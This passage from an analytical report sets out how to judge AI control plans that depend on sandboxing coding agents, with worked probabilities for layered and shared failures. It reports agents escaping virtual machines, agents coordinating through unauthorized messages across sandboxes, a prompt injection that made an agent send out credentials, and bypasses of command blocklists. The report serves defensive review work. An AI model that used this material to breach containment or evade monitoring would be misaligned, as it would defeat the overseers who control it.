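22% is therefore likely to be too high for more copies of the same model. For a more capable model, it could be too low, because that model can find flaws the older one would miss however many times it was run. Anthropic says that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. If a hypervisor's remaining escapes are all too hard for today's models, ten times the effort with those models might yield nothing, while the next model might find several in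 its first week.

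## Judging a control plan that depends on containment

A new model can find flaws that an older one missed, so nobody can certify a boundary for AI systems in general. A reviewer can only judge a claim that a particular boundary will contain a particular system for a particular period. The claim "The agent runs in a secure sandbox" is too vague to judge, because it could describe a container on a laptop or a virtual machine on a disconnected server.

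### What the claim should state

Suppose a company wants to run ten copies of a capable coding agent for a year, each in its own virtual machine behind a network filter. A reviewer would need at least the following information. The answers are invented.

| What the claim should state | Example answer |
|---|---|
| The boundary and its version | Hypervisor 8.2, its host kernel and a separate network filter with two approved destinations |
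| The effort assumed against it | Ten agents working all year, with 1% of their time spent on getting out |
| The period and number of deployments | One year, ten deployments |
| The breach rate and its source | About 10% a year for each layer, from three breaches in 30 product-years of similar products |
| How fast the company applies patches | Typically two days, and nine at most, over the past year |
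| What happens after a breach | Staff on duty can cut off all ten agents within five minutes, and last rehearsed this in October |

The description of the boundary should cover every component the boundary depends on. In Vercel's sandboxes, for example, the weak point was the host's kernel rather than Firecracker. The description should also list what the boundary lets through. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Outsiders showed that a user's files could be sent out through Anthropic's own online service, which the network filter had to allow for the product to work. Anthropic now thinks of approving a destination as permitting the use of everything it offers. CoSAI, an industry coalition, similarly separates what an agent can reach from what it may do there.

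The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim guidance on AI agents on August 20, 2026. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists its four levels of network access:

| Level | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations |
| 3 | Only the AI model's own service |
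| 4 | Nothing outside, with the model running inside the sandbox |

The level alone is not enough to judge a plan, because a list of two destinations and a list of two thousand are both level 2. A setup called a "sandbox" can still be level 1. UK AISI says open internet access was standard in its hacking tests and common in other evaluations of frontier models.

A control plan should not count a list of forbidden commands as a layer of containment, because such lists are too easy to bypass. One paper surveyed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested 1,709 of these lists and found a way around 69% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass.

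The risk of a breach depends heavily on how much time the agents are assumed to spend trying to escape. Ten agents working around the clock put in 87,600 hours a year, and 1% of that is 876 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. The invented hypervisor with three breaches in ten years had received about six months of expert work a year. If the agents match an expert's hourly output, spending 1% of their time on escape would double the effort behind the hypervisor's record, and spending all of it would multiply that effort by about 100. An AI control plan that assumes 1% would need a good reason for that figure.

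A control plan should give the source of its breach rate because few direct comparisons of isolation designs exist. Rashidi found that researchers test these designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. A company that says its sandbox is stronger than the usual ones may have no test results to support this.

A reviewer should ask for the dates when patches were installed rather than a patching policy, which would not reveal a missed patch. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding its breached package server in July 2026 without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. A list of installation dates would have revealed this.

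The plan for a breach also needs testing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organizations that test agents to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC also wants operators to be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

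An outside review supports the claim that a boundary is sound only if the reviewers could examine the boundary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' activity after the Hugging Face incident. The blogger Martin Alderson points out that METR had six days on site, and that until its third visit its data covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The terms of METR's review also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the quality of the repairs. Its findings may help explain how the agents behaved, but they can't show that the new boundary is sound.

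### How much a second layer adds

The example company has two layers, each with a 10% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

But a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in a kernel that both layers depend on, defeats both at once. Suppose a fifth of each layer's failures are of this kind. Each layer's 10% then consists of 2% for shared faults and 8% for faults of its own. The agent can get out if a shared fault occurs or if both layers happen to fail separately:

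0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 2.64%

This is more than two and a half times the figure for independent layers. One fifth is only an assumption, so a reviewer should try other values:

| Share of failures that are common-cause | Chance that both layers fail in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% |

A third layer with the same 10% failure rate would help little if the shared faults defeated it too, because the total would be 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.1%. Halving the common-cause share from 20% to 10% would help more, lowering the total for two layers to 1.8%.

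The error from assuming independence also grows as the layers improve. If two layers each fail 1% of the time, assuming independence gives a 0.01% chance that both fail. If one-fifth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both, the chance is about 0.21%, or 21 times as high. A plan that multiplies several small probabilities to get a tiny one therefore needs especially good evidence that the layers fail independently.

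The breach rate is an even larger source of uncertainty. Three breaches in 30 product-years are compatible with a yearly failure chance of 2% to 25%. If both layers have the same failure chance, the chance that both fail ranges from 0.4% to 9%, still assuming a one-fifth share.

To estimate the share, a reviewer can list everything both layers depend on. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes a shared dependency in OpenShell, a tool for confining agents. OpenShell's network proxy and supervisor run on the same kernel as the agent's programs, so an attack on the kernel could corrupt the controls. Red Hat's sandboxed containers avoid sharing the host's kernel by running each group of containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

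A plan can therefore have more controls than layers. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Two of them operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an agent took full control of the guest. The other four depend on the guest, so a reviewer should count them as one layer.

Layers can also depend on the same person. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey relies on its rules being written by someone honest, and that none addresses mistakes in writing them. If an engineer wrongly believes that an agent needs access to the live database, they may open both the network filter and the database's own permissions, which removes both layers without any software failing.

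### Why ten deployments are not ten separate risks

If the ten deployments were separate, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be

with independent layers: 1 − (1 − 0.01)^10 = 10%

with a one-fifth common-cause share: 1 − (1 − 0.0264)^10 = 23%

The second figure is better, but it still depends on deployments being independent of each other. Ten deployments of the same hypervisor have the same flaws, and if a company copies one setup ten times, any mistakes in that setup are in all ten.

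The result depends on which faults the deployments share:

| Assumption | At least one of ten breached | All ten breached |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments are separate | 23% | Practically zero |
| The 2% for common-cause faults affects all ten at once; other failures are separate | 8% | 2% |
| Every fault affects all ten at once | 2.6% | 2.6% |

In each row, an average of about 0.26 deployments fail a year. Sharing software makes it less likely that at least one deployment fails, but far more likely that they all fail together. If a single escaped agent could do the worst damage the company fears, the middle column matters most. The last column matters most if recovery depends on most of the agents staying contained, for instance because the company needs them to repair the damage.

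The attempts may not be separate either. According to Green, OpenAI's agents used their unauthorized messages to divide up work. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), adds that agents in separately isolated sandboxes left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. Ten agents that can communicate this way could search for flaws as a team and share what they find. The claim should therefore list every service that the deployments share, even if each deployment has its own virtual machine.

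### What Anthropic relies on containment for

Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude explains why the company relies on boundaries. It divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows as agents get more access. By the time of the article, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

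Anthropic's own figures show why it doesn't rely only on supervision or on the model. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of requests grew. An automated replacement for these approvals misses about 17% of overeager actions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped this, because the request came from the user and looked routine.

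Anthropic also says that a tight boundary allows users to relax oversight. This is reasonable for ordinary coding, where constant approvals provide little protection anyway. But a control plan that relaxes oversight because of a boundary can't count on the full protection of both. For high-security settings, Anthropic's deployment documentation suggests layering several controls, such as container isolation, network restrictions and checks on outgoing requests.

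Developers tightened their boundaries after the incidents of 2026. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it was setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Alderson infers that outgoing traffic had not been well controlled before. In September, according to Green, OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot. Alderson thinks the obvious lesson is to run hacking tests only on clusters without internet access, but had not seen either company promise to do so.

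### Are ordinary virtual machines still enough?

The Trail of Bits tester thinks an ordinary virtual machine exposes too much code to an agent with strong hacking skills. Schneier agrees and quotes the tester's warning that even a harmless feature such as a display exposes more code.

Anthropic, by contrast, reports that the hypervisors and other established isolation software in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was its own network proxy. Those products include Claude Cowork, which has run in virtual machines on the hypervisors that come with macOS and Windows. On this evidence, a company with limited time should check the parts it built itself before replacing its hypervisor.

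The two findings are compatible because they concern different situations. Anthropic's record comes mostly from office work and coding, where few agents will have seriously tried to attack the hypervisor, whereas Trail of Bits told an agent to escape. An ordinary virtual machine may be adequate against accidents, but its record in ordinary use is weak evidence for a control plan. A plan that relies on an ordinary virtual machine should at least include a test of the exact version and settings the company will use, against the strongest available model.

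### Is a container ever enough?

Makers of container software now warn against relying on containers alone. Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?* notes that a kernel flaw bypasses all the controls in a sandbox that shares the host's kernel, and that the default settings are permissive. Docker recommends small virtual machines for autonomous agents that need to use Docker extensively and that the user can't trust with the host, according to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*. Docker offers both containers and virtual machines, so it has some interest in selling the stronger product, but the large number of kernel flaws found in 2026 supports its advice.

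The NCSC treats isolation as a scale, which Turner describes as running from an agent sharing a machine with other work, with no isolation, to dedicated hardware. For particularly risky activities, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment the most robust choice, with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand. It also warns that agents might find flaws or configuration mistakes in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency also advises separating the agent's workspace from its supporting systems and from the servers that run the model. This separation should reduce common-cause failures as well as add layers.

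A separate kernel for every agent may be excessive. Janet Kuo, an engineer quoted in Superuser, thinks standard containers may be fine for agents that only summarize text or do calculations, and would reserve stricter sandboxes for agents that run generated code, issue commands or use the network. This distinction is sensible because an agent that can't run code has few ways to attack a kernel. But the argument for using a standard container no longer applies if somebody later gives the agent a tool such as a command line.

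Some products also fall between a container and a virtual machine. Claude's chat website runs code in gVisor, which handles most of a container's kernel requests itself, so few reach the host's kernel. A rule that every agent needs a hypervisor would exclude gVisor, even though it addresses the same weakness as a hypervisor. How much of the host's kernel an agent can reach is therefore a better test than whether the product is called a container. A standard container alone would be hard to justify for the agents in the example, which run code all year.

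### What small boundaries and fast patches can support

InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the Trail of Bits tests. Firecracker provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained, and the article recommends minimal virtual machines and rapid patching. The two measures reinforce each other. The hypervisor in the earlier patching example had a known hole for about 75 days a year, while a smaller hypervisor with one disclosed escape a year and a two-day patching delay would have a known hole for about two days.

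A control plan should count fast patching as reducing only the part of the breach rate that comes from known flaws. Suppose a layer has a 10% chance of failing each year, with 6 percentage points from known flaws and 4 from undisclosed ones. Patching seven times as fast would reduce the 6 points to about 0.9, so the total would fall to about 4.9%, not to a seventh of 10%.

To reduce the remaining 4 points, the operator has to give the agent less code to attack, prove more of that code correct, or search it for flaws before running the agent. A minimal or verified boundary makes all of these easier, so it can justify assuming a lower rate than for an ordinary hypervisor. But small size is not enough. Anthropic found that the weakest layer is usually the one a company built itself, partly because well-resourced attackers have tested the established products for years. A short proxy program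 that only one company uses may have had no serious testing.

### Counting on delay and detection

A more modest argument for containment is that a boundary buys time and leaves evidence even if it eventually fails. An agent has to work to get through, and the work may show up in logs. The chance of serious harm is then

P(harm) = P(breach) × P(staff fail to stop the agent in time)

If the yearly chance of a breach through two layers is 2.64%, staff who stop nine breaches in ten would reduce the yearly chance of harm for one deployment to about 0.26%, or to about 1.3% if they stop only half.

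The OpenAI case shows that a run can continue even after staff detect a problem. Green reports that an internal team saw an agent's message on the package server in late May and did nothing, and that the security team acted only on July 4–5, when traffic from the agents crashed the server. According to OpenAI's own account, quoted by Alderson, responders correctly traced a June 27 alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Anthropic has also admitted that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. The UK Defence Journal reports that the NCSC's technology chief said relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough".

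Detection may also become less reliable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A strong boundary can also make monitoring harder. Anthropic found that customers' security software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and that the event logs it offers instead are not equivalent to live monitoring.

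These failures are a reason to decide in advance what will stop a run. If certain alerts automatically halt an agent until a person approves a restart, nobody has to decide under pressure whether to stop it. False alarms can waste little time. If each of the ten agents has one a month and each halts the agent for an hour, the company loses 120 of its 87,600 agent-hours a year, or 0.14%. With eight-hour halts, it would lose 1.1%.

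If stopping an agent depends on people, the plan should state when they are available. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the hours an agent can run. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests starting experiments during office hours and extending them to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

The monitoring should also be independent of the boundary. The 0.26% figure assumes that staff are equally likely to notice every kind of breach. If the monitor runs on the same kernel as both layers, a common-cause fault could disable all three. The yearly chance of harm would then be

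0.02 + 0.0064 × 0.1 = 2.1%

or about eight times as high, even though staff still stop nine in ten of the other breaches. Moving the monitor and the controls that halt the agent to separate machines would bring the figure back toward 0.26%, provided that those machines don't depend on the same software.
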